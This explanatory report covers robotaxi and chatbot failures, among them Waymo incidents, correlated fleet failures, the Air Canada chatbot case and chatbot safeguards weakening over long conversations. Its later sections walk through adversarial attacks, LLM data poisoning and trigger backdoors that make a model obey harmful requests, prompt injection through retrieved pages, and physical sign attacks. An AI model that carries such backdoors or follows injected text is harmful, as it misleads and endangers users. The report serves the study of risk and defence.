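The update didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. The car's response to its uncertainty was sensible, but the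 person meant to resolve it made a mistake. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had been adequate for 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The construction zone failures also returned after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases. Six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo said that in the May cases the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better recognition would not correct a wrong priority, so the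 June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone.

Even so, Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes how three Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic the next day. California's motor vehicle department banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the country. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The repeated incidents suggest that fixing known cases can leave a broader weakness in place, since road crews can mark closures in many ways.

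Flooding exposed a different weakness, in how the system responds to a hazard it has detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, but only slowed down before driving on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a high risk of flooding that same day, but in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were still entering flooded streets, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

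### Blocked emergency crews and stalled fleets

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency", the kind of shortcoming that ISO 21448 covers. It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Developers who treat them that way may leave them out of ordinary test scenes.

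One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was there, but a car that reacts only to gestures it can currently detect might treat the instruction as over.

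Emergency crews also suffered when many Waymos stalled in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, which could cut cars off from remote help altogether.

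Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this may overstate the number of cars, since one car can stop several times. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually. Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

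Remote assistance can quickly become overloaded. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Suppose all 70 are on duty, each answer takes one minute, and 1,000 cars each need an answer once an hour. Only 17 assistants are needed for that workload. If a blackout makes each car request help after every five minutes of driving, the 70 assistants can still answer only 70 cars a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 14 minutes, driving for five and standing still for nine. This can happen even if every car follows its instructions correctly, and no car can detect that the queue is the cause.

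Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's remedy was to notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for confirmation. This reduces the queue of requests but also removes a check that the company introduced out of caution.

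At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, according to a traffic police officer cited by The Express Tribune (2026). Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., found no injuries and suspected a "system failure" (Caixin Global, 2026). The event is good evidence that a fleet can stop together, but it provides little evidence about how to prevent this because "system failure" doesn't identify what failed.

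### Why a fleet fails together

Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on a given evening. If their errors are independent, an average of one driver stalls per evening, and a hundred stalling on the same evening is practically impossible. Now suppose 1,000 taxis run identical software with a fault that some citywide condition triggers on one evening in 1,000. The average is still one stalled car per evening, but all 1,000 stalls happen on the same evening.

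Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let N be the number of cars, p the chance that any one of them fails, and ρ the correlation between the failures of any two, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number of failures is

N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ].

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how widely the number of failures varies around its average. In the example it is about 1 car if ρ is 0 and about 32 if ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 3.3. A low failure rate per car, or a better crash record than human drivers, therefore doesn't rule out a day on which much of the fleet fails.

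Waymo's construction zone record shows this clustering. Of the 13 entries in the June recall, 12 happened on two days, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. The cars had the same software and met similar closures, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead others. Cars that fail together can also block each other, as some robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout, according to Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote assistants treat every car separately.

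Human drivers' mistakes aren't fully independent either. Black ice makes many drivers skid on the same morning, and in Austin five human drivers passed the same school bus as the Waymo. But the Austin drivers' mistakes didn't make drivers in Atlanta more likely to pass a bus, whereas a faulty update can change how cars behave in every city that receives it.

Shared software also makes repairs much faster. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days after it found the school bus fault, and nobody could retrain that many human drivers so quickly. A fast update helps only if developers have found the right fault, as the later school bus incidents show. Shared software also gives developers a reason to release updates gradually, so that a new fault appears in a few cars before it reaches the rest.

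### The refund Air Canada's chatbot promised

A chatbot can repeat one wrong answer to every customer who asks the same question. Even one customer's case can cost the company money, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

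Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal replied that the company was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

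The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information on which a customer reasonably relied. Air Canada therefore had to compensate Moffatt, but the policy the chatbot described didn't become the airline's policy for everyone else. The tribunal received no explanation of how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't prove that a language model made up the rule. Whatever the cause, the answer was fluent and specific, and nothing in it suggested that Moffatt should doubt it.

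### When a user is in crisis

Most evidence about chatbot users in crisis comes from general-purpose products rather than support chatbots. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time. The share is probably smaller among users of support chatbots, but developers may have done much less to prepare those chatbots for such messages.

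Tests with single questions can miss important risks that arise in long conversations. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude consistently withheld direct answers to the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but the chatbots' responses to questions of intermediate risk were inconsistent. The study didn't test what happens after hours of conversation.

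In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

A likely reason is that a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A company's 500 words of instructions make up most of the text at the start, but only about 1% after 50,000 words of conversation. Very long conversations may also be rare in the safety training, which would make them a case of distribution shift. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that performance fell by an average of 39% when a simulated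 user revealed a task bit by bit instead of all at once, partly because models made early assumptions and then stuck to them. The study used tasks such as programming and mathematics, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't measure the danger to someone in distress.

Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards didn't weaken. Suppose each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being seriously harmful. The chance of at least one such reply is about 1% in a conversation of ten replies, but

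1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

in one of a thousand. Testers therefore need to measure both the failure rate per reply and whether that rate rises as the conversation continues. OpenAI later reported that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. That is encouraging for such difficult cases, but it still allows failures in up to one in 20 of them, and OpenAI itself chose the conversations and defined success.

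Similar failures are now the subject of lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The allegations are unproven, and individual conversations can't establish how often such failures happen. Age-specific protections would do little for an adult if the chatbot's safeguards stop working during a long conversation.

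## How a deliberate attacker changes the calculation

Target failure rates, such as one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours, assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail. An attacker can look for the conditions in which it fails and then create them. A self-driving taxi or chatbot with an excellent safety record may therefore fail almost every time someone attacks it.

### From one in a billion to near certainty

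The argument has four premises:

1. The system fails on some inputs, even if these are extremely rare in ordinary use.
2. An attacker can find such an input much faster than chance would produce it.
3. The attacker can present the input again, and the system will usually fail again.
4. The attacker can pass the input on to people who could never have found it themselves.

A failure rate measured in ordinary use puts no upper limit on the failure rate under attack. Let F be the set of inputs on which the system fails, and let P be the probability distribution of inputs in ordinary use. Random testing estimates only P(F), which may be one in a billion. An attacker chooses a different distribution, Q, and Q(F) can be close to 1.

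A simplified sign reader shows how an attacker could cause an error that random noise almost never would. Suppose the system looks at 10,000 pixels and reports a stop sign as long as a score stays above zero. For one image, the score is 6. Making any one pixel slightly lighter or darker moves the score up or down by 0.01. If every pixel changes at random, most of the effects cancel out. Their total has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the chance of a drop of 6 is about one in a billion. An attacker who knows which change lowers the score at each pixel can lower it by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. Even changes a tenth as large would lower it by 10, which is enough to make the system miss the sign.

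Real networks are more complicated, but attackers exploit the same effect. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that uses the network's weights to calculate the harmful direction for every pixel in a single step. Attackers who can't see the weights can send altered images and watch how the answers change. With recent techniques, this typically takes fewer than 1,000 attempts.

An attack that fools one taxi can often fool the rest of the fleet, because every taxi runs the same weights. It can fail because a sign looks different from each angle and a language model chooses its words partly at random, but the attacker can try again. An attack built on a substitute model may also succeed against the real one, since networks trained for the same task often divide their inputs in similar ways. Researchers have also found single patterns that cause errors when added to most images.

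An attack succeeds only if the attacker can produce an input in F, so the argument doesn't show that every attack succeeds. If a taxi fails only when hail falls during a solar eclipse, nobody can arrange those conditions. Accident statistics can't establish whether an attacker can produce such inputs.

### Describing the attacker

Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For the taxi, the attacker might be a passer-by who wants the car to run a stop sign, has never seen its software and can put stickers on the sign. For the chatbot, it might be a fraudster who wants to take over other people's accounts, can't read the company's instructions to the model and can send any number of messages. A claim of adversarial robustness needs to specify the threat model, because a sign reader that withstands stickers may still fail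 against someone who has gained access to the car's computer.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the model's weights and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to see how a system performs in the worst case.

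### Rating how hard an attack is

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, analysts use a threat model to rate risk by combining an attack's impact with its feasibility. They rate impact from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, finances, operation and privacy. For safety, they use the severity scheme from ISO 26262, according to *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022). Feasibility plays a similar role to exposure in ISO 26262, but a situation that is rare for a car isn't necessarily hard to exploit. Cars may spend little time on motorway exit ramps, for example, but an attacker can wait there for one.

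One of the standard's example methods adds up points for five kinds of difficulty, as Breier and Hou (2026) explain in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
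| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A matrix then combines feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5. An attack with severe impact gets a 2 if its feasibility is very low and a 5 if its feasibility is high. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) uses severe impact with high feasibility as its example of the highest risk. For major impact, the values run from 1 to 4.

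The next table applies this scale to two attacks. In one, a printed sticker makes the taxi misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In the other, a message gets a support chatbot to change the email address on someone else's account. The standard wasn't written for chatbots, and all the ratings are illustrative. "Follower" means someone who copies a published attack.

| | Sticker, inventor | Sticker, follower | Message, inventor | Message, follower |
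|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 24, low | 1, high | 4, high | 0, high |
| Impact | Severe | Severe | Major | Major |
| Risk value | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Developing the sticker takes months of expert work on a substitute model, but someone copying it needs only a printer, provided the published pattern works on this particular taxi, which is far from certain. The chatbot message is easy from the start, because the chat window is always open and a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. If the chatbot could only quote help pages, the message would be just as feasible, but its impact would be negligible and the risk value would fall to 1.

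Breier and Hou found the same difference between inventors and followers in attacks on car electronics. Using an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a computer's check of its own software scores 27, or very low feasibility, for the first attacker. Once someone has published the procedure, the attack scores 11, or high feasibility, for a follower with unlimited time to work on the part. Breier and Hou recommend rating attacks for followers, since cars can stay in service for well over a decade and today's research may become common knowledge long before the cars leave service.

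The scale has other weaknesses. An attack that takes five weeks gets 13 more points for time than one that takes four. Two other methods in the standard rate every attack that requires physical access as very low, whatever protection the component has. Breier and Hou also cite industry engineers who found that analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. The points are useful for comparing attacks and exposing assumptions, but they aren't probabilities.

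Analysts also have to compare each attack with easier ones. Anyone with a spanner can remove the stop sign, and if that has the same effect on the taxi as the sticker, the sticker adds nothing to the risk. Breier and Hou call this dominance. An attack's dominance can end when developers improve the system. If the taxi starts to use a map of where stop signs should be, removing the sign may no longer work, and a sticker that makes the taxi read a different sign could become the easiest attack left.

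### Exposure and motive

How much adversarial robustness a system needs therefore depends on the stakes, how many people can reach the system, and what they would gain by attacking it. The feasibility score covers access but doesn't account for what attackers would gain.

Suppose an automated message to the account chatbot costs a fraudster one cent, works once in 1,000 attempts and brings in $200 when it does. Each attempt then brings in 20 cents on average, and the fraudster can send thousands a day from another country. A failure rate of 0.1% might be tolerable for honest customers' requests, but here the fraudster can use the stolen money to pay for more attempts. To make the attack unprofitable, the company would have to reduce the success rate to below one in 20,000, raise the cost of each attempt or limit how much the fraudster can steal each time.

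Someone who attacks a self-driving taxi through its cameras usually has to go to a street, risks arrest and affects only the cars that pass. The attack seldom makes money, although a person who wants to hurt someone or discredit the company may not care. These limits depend on the route of attack rather than the product. Cars also receive data over the air, and someone who breaks into the company's update system could reach the whole fleet remotely.

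The crisis version of the chatbot doesn't fit this scheme well. Outsiders have little reason to attack it, but a customer who wants information about methods of suicide may rephrase the question until the chatbot answers. That customer is searching for a failure, as an attacker would, but is also the person the failure would harm.

### Are laboratory attackers realistic?

No publicly documented road crash appears to have been traced to an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues write in their introduction that altered images have caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes, but none of the real-world attacks they later describe is a vehicle crash. The lack of documented crashes is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but investigators might record an attack on a vehicle's camera as an ordinary perception error, especially if the attack used a sticker that someone had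 since removed.

Attacks on other kinds of AI are well documented where attackers can make money. The identity verification service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, many of them to claim unemployment benefits. The fraudsters used masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of 4,600 web pages about which a commercial phishing detector was uncertain. The researchers identified 100 of the pages as adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating the best change to each pixel.

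Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) conclude in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies shouldn't build hardened models. They argue that an attacker with full ("white-box") knowledge of a model usually has easier options. For example, someone able to alter a hospital scan undetected could more simply alter the patient's record. Attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time in one realistic evaluation, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. Hardening a model can also multiply the computation needed for training by 100 to 1,000 and reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

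They express this trade-off in a formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Attacks always fool the ordinary model, while the hardened model errs on them only as often as on other inputs. Leaving aside the cost of training, hardening pays if it reduces accuracy by less than

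z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

If an attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, k is 1 and the formula becomes z = pA. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the hardened model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

The result depends heavily on k. If one input in 10,000 is an attack and k is 1, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by no more than about 0.01 percentage points. If k is 1,000, it can lower accuracy by up to 8.6 points and still be worthwhile. The account chatbot has a high k, because a thief will exploit an account that an honest customer would give back. The taxi's k is close to 1, because failing to see a pedestrian is equally serious whatever the cause. The case against hardening the taxi's perception is therefore quite strong despite the high stakes, since a hardened model that misses more pedestrians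 every day could kill more people than a rare attacker would.

The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers respond to success. Once a message that works against a chatbot appears on a forum, p can rise from almost zero within a day. A success rate of 33% is also not reassuring if the attacker can retry, because five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time. Retrying is easier with chat messages than with road signs, where each attempt takes a trip and leaves evidence.

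White-box knowledge is also more realistic for some products than for others. Raff and colleagues accept that hardening is worthwhile when attackers have stolen a model or can take apart a distributed copy, as happened with an anti-virus program made by Cylance. A self-driving car sold to the public contains such a copy. Breier and Hou's list of attackers includes an analyst who buys a used unit of the same type and studies it in a laboratory for as long as needed. A taxi company that keeps all its cars faces less risk, at least until one is stolen or scrapped.

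Raff and colleagues are probably right that most attackers will take the easiest route. Attackers used mechanisms such as debugging ports, diagnostics or updates in seven of the ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou analysed, and attacked a cryptographic computation in only four. But this doesn't justify ignoring attacks on the model, because the easiest way to attack a public chatbot is often to send it a message.

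### The routes into a system

The table below arranges the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy by where the attacker gets in.

| Route | Taxi | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An altered road sign | A deceptive message, or prompt injection through a document the chatbot reads |
| Training data | Street scenes that a contractor labels wrongly on purpose | Web pages planted where the model's developer will collect them |
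| Supplied models and code | A ready-made vision network with a hidden flaw | A tampered language model from a public download site |
| Updates | A false software update sent to the fleet | A malicious new version of the model |
| Theft of data or models | A copy of the perception model on which to practise attacks | Customers' details or the company's confidential instructions |

Stealing a model is often preparation for another attack. An attacker can send a model many inputs, record its answers and train a substitute that behaves similarly. Even an inferior copy lets the attacker practice without limit and without alerting the company. Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model makes business sense, since the copy will be no better than the original. Models can also leak personal data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker works out whether a certain person's record was in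 the training data. If the data came from patients with a rare disease, this may reveal that the person has the illness.

Suppliers create a risk that a company can't see in its own code. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires carmakers to manage that risk. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's language model also inherits whatever went into training that model.

### How poisoning works

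Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from, or the documents it later retrieves, so that it misbehaves. Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything, which developers can usually detect because its test results fall. A backdoor is harder to find. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to some stop sign images in a training set and labels them "speed limit". During training, the network learns to associate the square with that label. It still reads other stop signs correctly, so it passes ordinary tests. If the attacker later puts a yellow square on a real stop sign, the network will nearly always misread it, even though this failure almost never happens by accident.

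Poisoning has happened outside laboratories. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot within 24 hours of releasing it in 2016 after users taught it to post offensive messages, and spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from what the public sent them. Large language models are vulnerable to a slower version of this attack because their developers collect text from across the web. Some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its contents.

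In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (fragments of text), to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of the training data, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take around 155,000 documents of this length.

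The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 after training. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the additional clean text.

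The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack's success. The model still refused most harmful requests without the trigger, so a routine safety test would have shown little wrong.

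These results undermine the idea that the size of a training set protects the model, but they don't show that 250 web pages can take control of a leading chatbot. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than, say, transferring accounts only to a certain person. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. The study also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the safety training that commercial models go through.

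Attackers don't always need a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in a popular training dataset (summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025) and compared the resulting models with clean ones. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when the misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers to test prompts increased by 4.8%, but scores on standard benchmarks didn't change. Alber and Yang's team also built a filter that checked answers against a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, although about a fifth of its alarms were false.

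The increase was modest, and Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, notes that it used only one training dataset. The study also only simulated the attack, so it doesn't show how much of the planted text would get past a developer's own filters. Its most useful finding for safety is that a hospital choosing a model by its benchmark scores could not have told the poisoned one from the clean one.

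An attacker with access to the finished model can change its weights directly, without touching the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that altering 1.1% of a model's weights could insert false biomedical facts while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers checked this with 1,025 false statements. Someone could upload such a model to a public site under a trustworthy name. Vassilev and colleagues add that backdoors in a supplier's model can survive both the customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

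### Defending against poisoning

A simple protection is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each dataset or model, so that anyone who downloads it can check that nobody has altered it since. Raff and colleagues suggest signing each training example together with its label, which would expose later changes and let developers return to an earlier, clean version. Neither measure helps if the data or model was poisoned before it was fingerprinted or signed.

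Another approach limits how much influence any one document can have. Developers divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and use the answer that gets the most votes. With 1,001 parts, 250 poisoned documents can corrupt at most 250 models. Each corrupted model can move one vote from the correct answer to a rival, so a correct answer that leads by more than 500 votes is guaranteed to win. However, training 1,001 large language models would be far too expensive.

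Raff and colleagues classify poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, partly because an attacker who had to change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. Souly and colleagues' results weaken that reason considerably. But the attacker still has to get poisoned documents past the developer's filters and wait months for a model that may never reach the intended target, and the effect may not survive later training.

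For a company that runs a support chatbot, tampering with what the model reads while in use is usually a more urgent danger than poisoning its training data. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* reaches the same conclusion about medical systems that retrieve documents or act as agents. An intruder who can edit one page in the company's help centre doesn't need to plant 250 training documents or wait for a new training run, and the chatbot may repeat the false text to the next customer who asks.

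## Attacks on what a vehicle perceives

An attacker who can't tamper with a taxi's software or training data can still change what reaches its sensors. A sticker on a sign, a beam of infrared light or a well-timed laser pulse may make the taxi detect a false object or miss a real one. Researchers have done this many times with recorded data and single sensors, and occasionally with production cars. It is much less clear how often such an attack would cause a crash.

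### Finding an adversarial example

An attacker can reverse the training process, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting an image to increase the error. Let x be the image, written as a list of brightness values, and y its correct label. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's output f(x) gets further from y. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δ(i)| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

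The bound ε keeps the change small. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, an ε of 8 limits the change in each pixel to about 3% of the range, which most people wouldn't notice. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, minimises the loss for that label instead.

Nobody can test every permitted change, because 17 options for each of 10,000 pixels make 17^10,000 images. The gradient, written ∇L, offers a shortcut. It gives, for every pixel at once, how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The standard method, which Madry and colleagues set out in 2018, takes many small steps in the harmful direction:

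x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(f(x(t)), y)) ].

For each pixel, the sign is +1 or −1 (or 0 if the gradient is zero), and α is the step size. The projection Π, which gives this "projected gradient" method its name, keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255.

Suppose a pixel starts at 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If brightening it keeps raising the loss, it goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stays there. But changes to other pixels may reverse the gradient when the pixel reaches 126, and the next step would then take it back to 124. A single large step would miss that reversal, so repeated small steps usually find stronger attacks. Developers use the same calculation in adversarial training, a defence that trains the network on the altered images.

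### What a physical attack must survive

A change of eight brightness levels rarely survives printing, sunlight and camera noise. The attack also has to work as the car approaches. If a 60 cm sign spans 120 pixels in the camera image at 5 metres, it spans only 20 pixels at 30 metres, so any detail narrower than 3 cm blurs into its surroundings.

Physical attackers therefore usually give up on invisibly small changes. They restrict the change to one area, such as a sticker, but make it as strong as they like there. They also look for a pattern that works on average across many viewing conditions:

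maximise the average of L(f(t(x + δ)), y) over random transformations t.

Each t imitates a change that could happen on the road, such as a different distance, angle or brightness. For example, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) tilted simulated images by 5 to 30 degrees and made signs up to 50 brightness levels lighter or darker in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*. A pattern that works only from one exact viewpoint scores badly in such a search. The attacker may also have to exclude colours that a printer can't reproduce.

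In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues showed that this approach could work on a real stop sign. They put black and white stickers on the sign, and a classifier then labeled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The classifier was a small research network, and the researchers cropped the images to the sign, whereas a car's software first has to find the sign in a street scene.

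### Cars that remember signs

Commercial systems are harder targets because an attacker usually can't see their weights. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that specially designed signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving, but success with one system is weak evidence about others.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports tests of three published attacks on four production cars. Such attacks either hide a real sign or make the car detect one that isn't there. Two of the 30 combinations tested worked every time and the rest never worked. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

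One likely reason is that commercial systems keep a sign in memory for some distance after recognising it, even if the camera no longer detects it. To hide a stop sign, an attack must therefore work throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign may need to work only briefly.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Let p(i) be the chance that the attack works on the i-th of n looks at the sign. If the looks are independent and the system remembers a sign after detecting it once, the chances of success are

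hiding a sign: p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n)

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n)).

If the camera gets 20 looks at a sign, an attack that hides the sign on 90% of looks has only a 12% chance of hiding it on all 20. A fake sign that fools the camera on 10% of looks has an 88% chance of fooling it at least once. These figures assume that the looks are independent, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so the effect is weaker in practice. Still, the share of fooled frames, which laboratory studies often report, can greatly overstate the danger of hiding a sign and understate the danger of faking one.

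Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make fake signs that look like graffiti or advertising but that a detector identifies as traffic signs. Only 21% of the people they asked saw a real sign in these pictures, compared with 90% for genuine signs. The attack works because people and networks recognise signs differently. When the researchers removed the word "STOP" from the generator's prompt, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but the detector still identified a stop sign in 82% of images.

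An attacker needs full access to a detector to design the pictures, but it can be a freely available detector rather than the car's own. Ma and colleagues printed their pictures as 60 cm posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The posters fooled the detector in 83.3% of frames overall. The fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but 47.8% at night, while the fake speed limit sign worked in more than 96% in all lighting.

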